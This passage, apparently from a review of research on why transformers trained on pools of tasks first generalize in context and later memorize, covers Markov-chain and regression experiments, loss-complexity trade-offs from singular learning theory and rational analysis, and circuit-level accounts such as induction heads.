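Now suppose a new chain switches with probability 0.6, and a sequence from it has 60 switches in 100 moves, again ending in A. The stored chain that switches with probability 0.9 fits this sequence poorly, but it fits better than the other stored chain by a factor of $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$. Bigram retrieval therefore still outputs 0.90.

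| Algorithm | B next, after A B A B A | B next, after a long sequence from the new chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 0.40 | about 0.50 |
| Bigram inference | 0.75 | about 0.60 (correct) |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On the new chain, bigram retrieval performs worst of the four algorithms. It would have done better with no context, because it would have averaged the two stored chains and predicted 0.50.

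The same thing happens in larger pools, even though a large pool might be expected to contain a chain close to any new one. Park and colleagues compared each newly drawn matrix with the nearest matrix in a large set and with the average of the whole distribution. With two states, the nearest matrix is the better match. As the number of states grows, the nearest matrix rapidly becomes a worse match while the average stays about as good, and enlarging the set helps only a little. Regression has the same difficulty in high dimensions, and a 10-state chain has 90 free parameters, compared with 8 in the usual regression task. With more context, bigram retrieval puts more weight on the nearest stored chain, so its predictions on new chains can get worse.

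### Two tests on a trained network

Park and colleagues used two tests to find out which algorithm a network resembles. One test shuffles the context, which keeps the number of times each state occurs but destroys the pattern of moves, so it should affect only a network that uses bigrams. In the example, A B A B A might become A B B A A. The unigram answers stay at 0.40 and 0.50, but the bigram answers fall from 0.75 and 0.90 to 0.50 each. The score is the increase in the network's error after shuffling, divided by the error of a predictor that knows only the true stationary distribution. Park and colleagues limit this score to the range from 0 to 1.

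The other test looks for traces of the pool. The researchers draw a fresh set of M matrices that the network has never trained on, and then a test chain that belongs to neither set. They give the network sequences from the test chain, build its predicted matrix, and find the closest matrix in the pool and the closest in the fresh set. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{divergence from the closest pool matrix}}{\text{divergence from the closest fresh matrix}},$$

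again limited to the range from 0 to 1. A network that works from the context alone has no reason to land nearer to either set, so its score should be about 0. A network that returns a pool matrix exactly scores 1. The two sets must be the same size, because a larger set would contain a closer match by chance.

The pool test is probably less sensitive to unigram retrieval, because unigram retrieval can return a blend of many stored chains when several have similar stationary distributions. As a check, Park and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and each algorithm's. The divergence for each algorithm was small in the region where the tests had placed it. Fitting a mixture of the four algorithms to the predictions gave similar results.

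A more extreme test used a context that repeated the states 0, 1, 2, a pattern that a randomly drawn chain would almost never produce. While unigram inference dominated, the network gave the same probabilities whatever the last state was. Once bigram inference dominated, the network continued the pattern with 100 percent accuracy. After more training, when bigram retrieval dominated, the network followed the most similar chain in the pool, and its accuracy fell to one third.

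### The map of phases

Park and colleagues ran the tests at many points in training for every pool size and plotted the results on a map, with training time on one axis and M on the other. Each algorithm dominates a connected region, which they call a phase. In outline, the phases come in this order:

| Chains in the pool | Phases during training |
|---|---|
| few (4, for example) | unigram algorithms, then bigram retrieval |
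| intermediate (roughly 32 to 1,024) | unigram algorithms, then bigram inference, then bigram retrieval |
| many (2,048) | unigram inference, then bigram inference until training ends |

The passing bigram phase is clearest in the run with 128 chains. At about 600 steps, the error on both pool chains and new chains drops suddenly as the network moves from unigrams to bigrams. The error on pool chains then keeps falling slowly, but the error on new chains starts to rise as the network drifts toward bigram retrieval. The drop comes within the first 1 percent of training and the drift takes up much of the rest, so the network learns to generalize much faster than it loses that ability.

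The sudden drop comes at nearly the same step for every pool size M large enough for bigram inference to appear. The later move to bigram retrieval does depend on M. With 2,048 chains, Park and colleagues found no noticeable bigram retrieval by the end of training, though it might have appeared in a longer run.

The same boundary on the map produces both the transient generalization seen when following one pool through training and the diversity threshold seen when comparing pools at one step. At step 839, the error on new chains falls slowly as M grows to 64 and then drops abruptly. Above 64 chains, there is almost no gap between the errors on new chains and pool chains. This threshold shifts during training. By the end, models trained on some pools of more than 64 chains have switched to bigram retrieval, so a threshold measured then would be higher.

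Gibson and colleagues reproduced the map with a similar two-layer network and 10 states. Bigram inference first appeared at about 94 chains. They estimate, from how the time to memorization grew with M, that a network trained on more than about 7,000 chains would never leave bigram inference. They also found that the network moves gradually from unigram to bigram retrieval but abruptly from unigram to bigram inference.

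The results are least certain for the start of training. In the pool test, networks with intermediate pools seem to start with retrieval, but Gibson and colleagues find unigram inference first for nearly every pool size. When Park and colleagues fit a mixture of algorithms to a network trained on 64 chains, they also find unigram inference before bigram inference. The algorithms are hard to distinguish at this stage. With many states, the stationary distributions of random chains are close to uniform, and Gibson and colleagues note that in large pools the two unigram algorithms make similar predictions, both close to giving every state the same probability.

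Halving or doubling the batch size made no significant difference to the results, and neither did changing the learning-rate schedule. The way the network encodes positions mattered more. When Park and colleagues replaced their relative-position encoding with one in which the network learns a separate code for each position, the observed diversity threshold rose from 64 chains to 256. With 128 chains, unigram retrieval then appeared long before either bigram algorithm. Network width and the number of states also shift the boundaries.

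### How the map compares with regression

The overall pattern matches regression. Networks trained on small pools learn the memorizing predictor, those trained on large pools learn the generalizing predictor, and those trained on intermediate pools come close to the generalizing predictor before moving to the memorizing one. The clearly transient cases had 16 to 128 tasks in the regression runs of Carroll and colleagues, and roughly 32 to 1,024 chains here. These ranges are weak evidence about which task is easier to memorize, because the networks, sequence lengths and task sizes all differ.

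Wurgaft and colleagues make a fairer comparison by applying the same measure to regression and to a simplified version of the Markov task. Each task in the simplified version is an urn containing balls of several types, and a sequence is a series of draws with replacement. The order of the draws carries no information, so a network needs only unigrams, and there is only one memorizing and one generalizing predictor. The measure takes a network's distance from the generalizing predictor, subtracts its distance from the memorizing predictor, and divides the result by the distance between the two predictors. After rescaling, 0 means that the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 means that it matches the memorizing one.

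Both maps split into a generalizing region and a memorizing region. At intermediate M, the networks start closer to the generalizing predictor and end closer to the memorizing one. So a network can generalize temporarily even in a task where bigrams don't help.

The full Markov task differs from regression mainly in what happens before the network reaches either predictor. Carroll and colleagues' regression networks went straight to dMMSE when the pool was very small, whereas the Markov networks go through a unigram stage first, even with small pools. Error on new tasks can also change direction more often in the Markov setting. It falls and then rises with 128 regression tasks, but it rises, falls and rises again with 8 Markov chains. With 16 chains, it rises and then falls.

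About a quarter of the way through training, the 16-chain network's error on new chains rises and then falls as the context gets longer. Park and colleagues explain this as a switch of algorithm within the sequence, from bigram retrieval, which settles on the wrong chain, to unigram inference.

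## First explanation: a balance of loss and complexity that shifts during training

In both tasks, a network trained on an intermediate pool approaches the generalizing predictor first, although the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss. One explanation is that the solution a network reaches depends on both loss and complexity, and that complexity matters less relative to loss as training continues.

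### A preference for simple solutions

Panwar and colleagues proposed half of this idea when they reported forgetting. A pool is a list of separate points, perhaps with a lot of unnecessary detail, whereas the Gaussian it was drawn from is smooth and easy to describe. If training is biased toward simple solutions, a network should learn the Gaussian more easily than the pool. Pools of 2 to 8 tasks would be exceptions, because such short lists are even simpler than the Gaussian. Consistent with this, networks trained on those pools never improved on new tasks.

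This was speculation, and they did not measure how simple any of these distributions is. They also suppose that a pool becomes less simple as it grows, yet they rank pools of 4,096 or more tasks as simpler than pools of 16 to 2,048, perhaps because a very large pool looks much like the Gaussian.

The bias would have to act during training, because Panwar and colleagues found no built-in bias in how a trained network uses its context. They trained networks on functions made of waves of different frequencies, then gave them contexts too short to determine which frequencies were present. The networks favoured low frequencies only when those had been more common in training.

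A preference for simplicity alone doesn't explain why ridge fades later, so Carroll and colleagues combine it with a preference for low loss. The trade-off between the two changes with the amount of training.

### Bayesian inference over weights

Several kinds of model, including deep linear networks, progress from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. Studies of these models each define complexity in their own way, and no general theory defines it for all neural networks. Carroll and colleagues therefore borrow from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights produce the same predictions.

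The theory is Bayesian, but its posterior is over the network's weights given the whole training set, whereas the posteriors behind dMMSE and ridge are over tasks given one context.

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and $\ell_n(\theta)$ for the average loss on $n$ training examples, where the loss is a negative log probability, as for Markov chains. (In regression, this is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant.) A single setting of the weights has zero probability, so the theory compares regions. The posterior probability of a region $U$ is proportional to

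$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\,\ell_n(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior over weights. The free energy of the region is $-\log Z_n(U)$, so lower free energy means higher probability. A region can have low free energy because its best weights have a very low loss, or because a large share of its weights do nearly as well as the best. Watanabe's formula separates these two contributions. When $n$ is large,

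$$-\log Z_n(U) \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss at the best point in the region and $\lambda$ is a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient.

### The local learning coefficient

The definition comes from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Start from a solution where the loss is at a local minimum, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume, in most cases following

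$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

(Some solutions add a logarithmic factor.) Suppose a model has two weights and a loss of $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$. The weights with a loss below $\varepsilon$ fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is only $\theta_1^2$, the second weight can take any value, and the weights with a loss below $\varepsilon$ fill a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The more freely the weights can vary without harming the predictions, the lower the coefficient and the simpler the solution.

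We can also read $\lambda$ as a number of bits. Halving an already small tolerance $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so specifying weights that are good enough takes $\lambda$ more bits.

In classical statistical models, every weight matters independently near the minimum, and $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. By that rule, every solution in Carroll and colleagues' network of 2.65 million weights, including ridge and dMMSE, would have the same coefficient of about 1.3 million. But neural networks have many redundant directions, so different solutions in the same network can have different coefficients.

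The term $\lambda \log n$ also follows from the definition. In the integral for $Z_n(U)$, weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-n\ell}$ times the volume of weights whose loss is within $1/n$ of the minimum, and this volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives $n\ell + \lambda \log n$, plus smaller terms.

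### Sampling nearby weights

Nobody can compute such volumes directly in a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. They start from the trained weights $\theta^*$ and take many small steps. Each step combines a push that lowers the loss on a random batch, a pull back toward $\theta^*$, and some Gaussian noise. The weights wander around the solution and spend most of their time where the loss is low. The estimate is

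$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss during sampling} - \text{loss at } \theta^*\big),$$

where the factor $n\beta$ sets the strength of the loss relative to the noise. If the volume follows $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the loss during sampling exceeds the minimum by $\lambda/(n\beta)$ on average, so multiplying by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$. In a simple solution, disturbing the weights raises the loss only a little.

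Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true coefficient is known from theory, and found it accurate. The true coefficient for a transformer is unknown, so the method can't be checked this way there. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure and points to two drawbacks of this one: the pull toward $\theta^*$ is ad hoc, and the sampling takes many passes through the data to converge.

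### Where the balance tips

Take two solutions to the same training problem. The simple one has the higher loss, by a gap $\Delta\ell$, and the complex one has the higher coefficient, by a gap $\Delta\lambda$. If the smaller terms cancel, the log-odds in favour of the complex solution are

$$n\,\Delta\ell - \Delta\lambda\,\log n.$$

The first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only with its logarithm. The simple solution can be far more probable at first, but the complex one always overtakes it eventually. With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 20, the balance tips when $n/\log n = 2{,}000$, which is near $n = 19{,}800$:

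| Examples, $n$ | Loss term, $0.01\,n$ | Complexity term, $20 \log n$ | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | simple |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | complex |

These values are logarithms of odds, so the change is abrupt. At 19,000 examples the simple solution is about 1,100 times as probable as the complex one, and by 21,000 the complex solution is more than 50,000 times as probable.

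With a loss gap of 0.001 instead, the balance tips near $n = 248{,}000$. If the complexity gap also doubles to 40, it tips near 527,000. A larger pool should change both gaps in these directions, because it brings dMMSE's loss closer to ridge's and gives dMMSE more tasks to store.

### Three sizes of pool

Carroll and colleagues apply this reasoning to the regression task. Ridge is the same solution whatever the pool, so only dMMSE's loss and complexity change relative to it:

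| Pool | dMMSE's loss compared with ridge's | dMMSE's complexity compared with ridge's | Expected course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | much lower | lower | straight to dMMSE |
| Intermediate | lower | higher | toward ridge, then to dMMSE |
| Large | slightly lower | much higher | to ridge, with no departure before training ends |

With a small pool there is no tradeoff, because dMMSE has both lower loss and lower complexity. In the intermediate range, a larger pool should delay the turn toward dMMSE. The change between these three cases should be gradual. These predictions agree with the paths that Carroll and colleagues observed, but Panwar and colleagues had already reported most of the pattern before anyone proposed the theory. A better test is whether the losses and coefficients differ as specified in the table.

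### The measured coefficients

Carroll and colleagues could measure the coefficient only for trained networks, because it depends on the architecture and a formula such as ridge has no weights. They used the network trained on unlimited tasks as a stand-in for ridge, and the networks trained on small pools as stand-ins for dMMSE. For each network, they ran eight chains of 4,000 sampling steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each.

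The loss gap between the two formulas shrank as the pool grew, as expected. The coefficient of the dMMSE-like networks rose with the number of tasks, starting below that of the ridge-like network and overtaking it at about the pool sizes where transience begins. This crossing is the best evidence for the account, since the earlier observations did not guarantee that it would happen at those sizes. With large pools, the coefficients settled at the value for ridge, which fits with those networks having ended up near ridge. Three smaller architectures gave similar results.

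Above 32 tasks, however, the coefficient of the dMMSE-like networks stopped rising. This was unexpected because storing 128 tasks should require more complexity than storing 32. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have only partly learned dMMSE by the end of training.

The prediction for intermediate pools can still hold despite the plateau, because a shrinking loss gap is enough to delay the change even if the complexity gap stays constant. The plateau is a bigger problem for large pools. No network trained on a large pool ends at dMMSE, so dMMSE's complexity can't be measured for those pools, and the claim that it is much higher than ridge's is extrapolated from a curve that had already flattened.

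The estimates themselves are also in some doubt. Carroll and colleagues compared the average loss at the beginning and end of the sampling for 25 saved networks, and in 22 of them it differed by less than 2 percent. In the other three, the sampling seemed not to have settled yet, and these included finished networks from small pools, which stand in for dMMSE.

Carroll and colleagues also estimated the coefficient throughout each training run to detect the change in complexity as it happened. For some of the smaller intermediate pools, it rose sharply at about the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest, as expected if the network moved from a simple ridge-like solution to a complex dMMSE-like one. For larger intermediate pools the rise was weak or absent, although the coefficient still ended above that of the network trained on unlimited tasks.

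One possible reason is that the coefficient was falling in every run at around that time, which could have hidden a rise caused by the switch to dMMSE. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues had earlier seen such a fall in a similar network, while many of its internal weights shrank to zero. The coefficient is also hard to interpret partway through training, because its definition assumes a local minimum and the network may not be at one.

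### A training run is not a posterior

The formula describes a Bayesian posterior after $n$ examples, but these networks are trained by gradient descent. A posterior covers all possible weights, while gradient descent follows a single path in small steps and can reach only the solutions on that path. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, Gibson and colleagues argue that the lowest pool size at which Markov networks generalize depends on which circuit forms first.

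Carroll and colleagues accept the gap. They use the formula as a qualitative guide and suppose that gradient descent follows some undiscovered principle that also depends mainly on loss and complexity. They do not convert training steps into a value of $n$. If each training sequence added one to $n$, the change in the worked example above would come within the first 20 steps at their batch size of 1,024. In their runs with 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks reached its minimum after thousands of steps.

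There is some evidence that gradient descent responds to this kind of complexity. Lau and colleagues found that training an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum led to lower coefficients and better accuracy on test images. The Bayesian formula contains none of these settings, so it cannot predict the strength of the effect. The effect also may not carry over to the regression task, where Raventós and colleagues found that batch size made practically no difference to which predictor a network ended near.

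The formula also drops terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$, including the contribution of the prior over weights. They matter most when $n$ is small, and the ridge phase comes early in training. In the example with gaps of 0.01 and 20, if the dropped terms favour the simple solution by 50, the tipping point moves from 19,800 to about 25,300. If they favour the complex solution by 200 instead, the simple solution is never more probable, so the theory predicts no ridge phase. Carroll and colleagues assume that these terms cancel between the two solutions and list this as a limitation.

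They also need the dropped terms to account for grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later learns a general rule. The network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one with equal loss, and the two main terms alone don't explain why the complex solution comes first.

For any finite pool, the formula implies that networks should eventually shift toward dMMSE. The networks above the diversity threshold showed no such shift by the end of training, and Carroll and colleagues leave the reason open.

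### A weighted average of two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues reach a similar trade-off using rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under given constraints. They aim to predict a transformer's outputs throughout training without looking at its weights.

They study three tasks: linear regression, the urn task and a classification task. In the last, each item is a random vector with a label of 0 or 1. The network receives noisy versions of several items with their labels, then another noisy version of one of those items, and must predict its label. The memorizing predictor ignores the labels in the context and compares the last item with stored items from the pool. The generalizing predictor compares the last item with the others in the context and copies the label of the closest matches.

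The formula treats the network's output at every stage of training as a weighted average:

$$\text{prediction} = p \times \text{memorizing prediction} + (1-p) \times \text{generalizing prediction}.$$

The weight $p$ is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor, given the training so far. Each predictor is itself an average over tasks, so there are two levels of Bayesian inference. The lower level infers the task from the context, and the upper level compares the two priors over tasks.

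Let $N$ be the number of training steps. The log-odds in favour of memorizing, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, are

$$\eta = \gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta\ell(M) - \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

The first term contains the loss gap $\Delta\ell(M)$, which is how much higher the generalizing predictor's loss is on pool tasks. In the second term, $K_{\text{mem}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the complexities of the two predictors. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

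For a Bayesian learner that used every example fully, the loss term would grow in proportion to $N$. Wurgaft and colleagues make this term grow more slowly because a neural network's loss is known to tend toward its final value along a power law, $A/N^{\alpha}$. The network therefore learns less from each step than from the one before. Over $N$ steps, these diminishing contributions add up to a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, four times as much training would provide only twice as much evidence.

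The complexity term stays fixed throughout training, whereas the corresponding term in Watanabe's formula grows with $\log n$. In both accounts, the loss term eventually outweighs the complexity term, and the closer the two predictors' losses are, the later memorization takes over.

As an example with invented numbers, say the complexity term is 20, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and the loss gap is 0.1. After 10,000 steps $\eta$ is −10, and the memorizing predictor has almost no weight. Its weight rises to about 6 percent after 30,000 steps, 50 percent after 40,000 and 91 percent after 50,000. Between those points the network's output is a blend of the two predictions, so under the formula the network switches gradually rather than at a single step.

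### Complexity as the size of a compressed file

Wurgaft and colleagues measure the complexity of each ideal predictor by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. They assume that a predictor's prior probability falls as $2^{-K^{\beta}}$, so predictors that need longer programs start out less probable. The exponent $\beta$ allows for a difference between how long a program is and how hard it is for a transformer to implement.

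No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so they estimate it by file compression:

1. Write each predictor as a short Python program, and remove comments and unnecessary spaces.
2. Add any data that the program needs. The memorizing predictor for the urn task, for example, needs a table of every urn in the pool.
3. Compress the result with four standard compression programs, and take the smallest size in bits.

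The memorizing predictor's file grows with M, while the generalizing predictor's file stays the same size for every pool because it needs no table. Wurgaft and colleagues can therefore calculate the complexity of dMMSE even for pools where no network ever learns it, which Carroll and colleagues could not do. But Wurgaft and colleagues' measure accounts for the network only through $\beta$, which they find is smaller in wider networks.

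### How well the formula fits

Each test of the formula covers 11 training runs with different pool sizes, at many points in training. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on 80 percent of these combinations of pool size and training time and held back the rest. They did this for 72 such sets of runs, varying the network width, context length and task dimension. An approach like Park and colleagues' mixture of algorithms, which fits separate weights for each combination, would often need more than 900 parameters per set instead of three.

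| Task | Match with the network's predictions (mean) | Correlation of $p$ with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |

The last column is the more demanding test. When the pool is large, the memorizing and generalizing predictors give similar answers, so almost any mixture of them would match the network well. The relative distance (0 for generalizing, 1 for memorizing) still distinguishes them, and $p$ follows it almost exactly even though the fitting procedure did not use it.

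The formula also predicts that, for a fixed pool, the relative distance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$ and changes fastest near the point where the two predictors have equal weight. Both predictions held in the urn task.

One-layer networks trained on urns also generalize temporarily, and they never form the two-layer circuits that other researchers use to explain transience in classification. Wurgaft and colleagues take this as a reason to look for an explanation that does not depend on any particular circuit.

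They then removed each of the three fitted numbers in turn, and the formula fitted worse every time. Without $\alpha$, every step counts equally, and the formula predicts memorization much too early. Without $\beta$, the penalty is the length of the compressed file, which penalizes the memorizing predictor far too heavily. A Bayesian learner with a preference for short programs therefore behaves like a transformer only when both the evidence and the penalty are weakened.

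These tests do not show that program length is the right measure of complexity. A table of random vectors hardly compresses, so the memorizing predictor's file grows roughly in proportion to M, and the penalty grows roughly as a power of M. Any other penalty for storing tasks that grew with M in the same way would fit about as well.

### Where the formula needs help

Using compressed size to measure complexity led to a wrong prediction in one group of experiments. In the classification task with 16 dimensions and few items, the two predictors have almost the same loss and their compressed files are about the same size. The formula therefore predicts no strong preference for memorizing, but the trained networks clearly memorized. For a transformer, storing a handful of items seems to be much simpler than learning to copy a label from the context. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore multiplied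 the size of the generalizing predictor's file by five in the three affected sets of runs. The formula then fit well, although it still gave too little weight to memorizing for some small pools.

They describe the link between a program's length and its complexity for a transformer as a crucial limitation. For instance, the file sizes exclude the software libraries that both programs use, and some operations in those libraries may be much easier for a transformer than others.

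The formula also does not describe the beginning of training. At $N = 0$ the loss term is zero and the complexity term favours generalizing, so the formula predicts that an untrained network generalizes perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors describes the network reasonably well. By then the network has already learned to generalize to some extent, and the formula does not explain how. It also does not explain why the network generalizes rather than underfitting the pool in some other way, because it includes only two candidates. Wurgaft and colleagues justify leaving out alternatives, such as always predicting the average, by observing that they stop describing the network very early in training.

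They tested the formula on sequences from pool tasks and left extending it to new tasks for later work. The match is therefore direct evidence about how networks treat the tasks they train on, but only indirect evidence about the rise and fall in performance on new tasks.

Finally, the networks did not always follow the predicted curve to its end. The formula predicts that, with enough training, the memorizing predictor takes all the weight whenever its loss is lower. But in runs with a constant learning rate, the relative distance often levelled off before reaching 1. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some networks closer to the prediction. In regression, this worked when the learning rate rose for the first 500 steps before falling, but not when it rose for the first 5,000. The formula cannot account for this difference because it has no term for the learning-rate schedule.

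## Second explanation: a race between circuits that form at different speeds

The formulas in the first explanation compare finished solutions but don't describe how a network builds them. A second line of work starts with that process. A circuit is a set of connections inside a network that carries out one method. If memorizing and generalizing use different circuits, both can begin to form at the start of training, and the one that forms faster determines how the network behaves first. The memorizing circuit takes longer to form when there are more tasks to store, but the generalizing circuit works from the context alone and doesn't need to store them. With enough tasks, the generalizing circuit should therefore form first, even if the network has room to memorize every task.

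### Copying a label or storing it

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, worked this idea out for a classification task. The pool contains M items, each a random vector of 63 numbers with a fixed label of +1 or −1. A sequence lists L = 100 labelled items from the pool and then repeats one of them without its label, which the network must supply. As in the task of Singh and colleagues, the network can copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. (M counts stored items here, not rules that generate sequences, but it has the same role as the number of tasks.)

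Testing the network on new items measures copying, because it can find their labels only in the context. Testing it on an item from the pool that doesn't appear in the context measures memory.

The network has one attention layer followed by a feedforward block, a stack of ordinary layers that processes each position separately. With far fewer than 10,000 items, the network memorized the labels and never learned to copy. With far more, it learned to copy instead, and its copying accuracy stayed at chance for a long time before jumping to nearly 100 percent.

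Networks trained on pools just above the threshold of about 10,000 items learned to copy, although their feedforward block had the capacity to memorize the items. Nguyen and Reddy tested this capacity by training the block alone on pools of 500 to 50,000 items. Its errors fell fast enough to show that it would memorize all the items in each pool if trained for long enough.

### Reducing the attention layer to two numbers

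To find out what sets the threshold, they replaced the attention layer with a model that has only two adjustable numbers. The sharpness $s$ controls how strongly the layer focuses on the item in the context that matches the unlabelled one. The gain $g$ controls how much the labels it reads count toward the answer. The feedforward block receives only the unlabelled item $x$ and outputs a score $f(x)$. The two outputs add up:

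$$\text{score} = f(x) + g\sum_{j=1}^{L} a_j \ell_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s\,x_j^\top x}}{\sum_i e^{s\,x_i^\top x}},$$

where $\ell_j$ is the label of item $j$ and a positive score favours +1. At $s = 0$, each of the 100 items gets 1 percent of the attention, so the matching label has almost no influence.

Let $u$ be the average probability that the feedforward block gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls toward zero as the block memorizes. Early in training, gradient descent changes the two numbers at the rates

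$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx \frac{u}{L}\,e^{s}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} \approx \frac{u}{L}\,g\,e^{s}.$$

The factor $1/L$ appears because only one of the $L$ items matches. The factor $u$ appears because training changes weights only to the extent that errors remain. A larger gain makes the sharpness grow faster, and greater sharpness makes both grow faster, so a long plateau ends in a sudden rise. During the plateau, the attention layer contributes almost nothing to the answers, and the feedforward block memorizes at its usual speed. Memorizing slows the development of copying but isn't slowed in return until copying appears.

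Solving these equations from a gain of zero and a small starting sharpness $s_0$ shows that copying appears at the time $t$ when

$$2\int_0^t u\,dt' \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\,L\,e^{-s_0}.$$

With an unlimited pool, $u$ stays at 1/2 and the left side equals $t$, so the network learns to copy at $t \approx 2.5L$ when $s_0$ is near zero. With a finite pool, the left side levels off as the block memorizes. If it levels off below $2.5L$, the network never learns to copy.

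Nguyen and Reddy measured this final level in the separately trained blocks and found that it grows as $M^{0.7}$, so ten times as many items take about five times as long to memorize. The right side of the equation does not contain $M$. The threshold is the pool size at which the two sides are equal.

### Testing the model on the full network

Nguyen and Reddy chose the two-number model, a simplification, for its behaviour and did not derive it from the transformer, so its predictions need testing on the original network. The model predicts that the threshold grows with the context length $L$ as $L^{1/0.7}$, or about $L^{1.43}$, and they measured an exponent of 1.41. Doubling the context length therefore multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. Copying takes longer to learn in a longer context, so the pool must be larger to delay memorizing by as much. The median time to learn copying from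 unlimited items also grew in proportion to $L$, as predicted, including in a two-layer transformer.

The factor $e^{-s_0}$ makes the result sensitive to the random starting weights. Under the model, a network near the threshold should learn to copy fairly early or never, because the left side of the equation rises quickly at first and then flattens. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold with different random seeds. Over about 450,000 steps, the networks in the runs with 9,666 items split into these two groups, with few in between.

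### Why copying later fades in this task

Once the network can copy, few errors are left to drive memorizing, which slows by a factor of about $e^{-g}$. The gain keeps growing, ever more slowly, and copying never fades. To make it fade, Nguyen and Reddy had to add weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero throughout training. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$ on the gain, it settles where

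$$g\,e^{g} = \frac{r}{\lambda}.$$

$r$ starts near 1 and falls toward zero as the feedforward block assigns higher probability to the right labels. For $\lambda = 0.001$, the gain is about 5.2 at $r = 1$, 1.7 at $r = 0.01$ and 0.6 at $r = 0.001$. As predictions come to rely more on stored labels, copying no longer reduces the loss enough to offset the penalty, and it disappears.

The full transformer behaved the same way. Copying faded only when the attention layer had much stronger weight decay than the feedforward block. This dependence is specific to a task in which both methods can get every label right, so neither can reach a lower loss than the other. In regression and Markov chains, the memorizing predictor has a lower loss, so explaining the return to memorization may not require weight decay.

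### Tracing circuits in a Markov network

In the classification model, the separation between the two circuits is an assumption. Gibson and colleagues looked for separate circuits in a trained two-layer transformer, using the Markov task of Park and colleagues with 10 states and sequences of up to 256 states. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feedforward block. Every block adds its output to a running total that later blocks read, so the input to a block is a sum of separate contributions. Gibson and colleagues treat each contribution as an edge between two blocks and count 23 edges, after splitting attention into its component operations. They trace a circuit as follows:

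1. Run the network on 512 sequences and save what passes along every edge.
2. Run it again, but on one edge replace the saved vectors with their average over the 512 sequences. This removes whatever that edge conveys about a particular sequence.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones. The larger it is, the more the edge matters.
4. Keep the edges with a normalized importance above 0.25.
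5. Remove all the other edges together and check that the predictions survive. Then add or remove single edges to see whether the circuit has too few or too many.

The last step corrected one or two edges in three of the four circuits. In the unigram inference circuit, the first attention block averages the states in the context, and the feedforward block after it turns the average into a prediction. The unigram retrieval circuit uses the same average, but both feedforward blocks then combine it with the current state to produce a stored chain's transition probabilities. The two bigram circuits also use the second attention block, in different ways.

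### How the statistical induction head works

In the statistical induction head, which performs bigram inference, the first attention block looks one step back at every position and writes a copy of the previous state next to the current one. The second attention block then searches for positions where this copy matches the state at the end of the context. In the context A B A B A, which ends in A, it finds two:

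| Position | State | Copy of the previous state | Match with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | A | B | no |
| 4 | B | A | yes |
| 5 | A | B | no |

Averaging the states at positions 2 and 4 gives B with probability 1, the observed frequency of B after A. (Exact bigram inference gives 0.75 because of add-one smoothing, which the average alone does not supply.)

Gibson and colleagues traced a circuit that differs from this textbook version only in that the pairs of states pass through the first feedforward block before the second attention block uses them. They judge that the outcome is the same.

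### How the memorizing circuit works

Bigram retrieval also starts with the first attention block fetching the previous state. The first feedforward block then encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector. The second attention block averages these vectors over the whole context, without any matching. Gibson and colleagues call the result a task vector, because it identifies the chain that produced the sequence. The second feedforward block combines the task vector with the current state to output that chain's probabilities for the next state.

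The encoding has to be nonlinear. If each pair's vector were the sum of a vector for the earlier state and a vector for the later state, the average would only reflect how often each state appears as the earlier or later member of a pair. For example, in both A B A B A and A A B B A, A and B each appear twice as the earlier member and twice as the later member, so a linear encoding would give the two contexts the same average, even though the state changes at all four moves in the first and at only two in the second. The feedforward block distinguishes them by giving each pair its own code.

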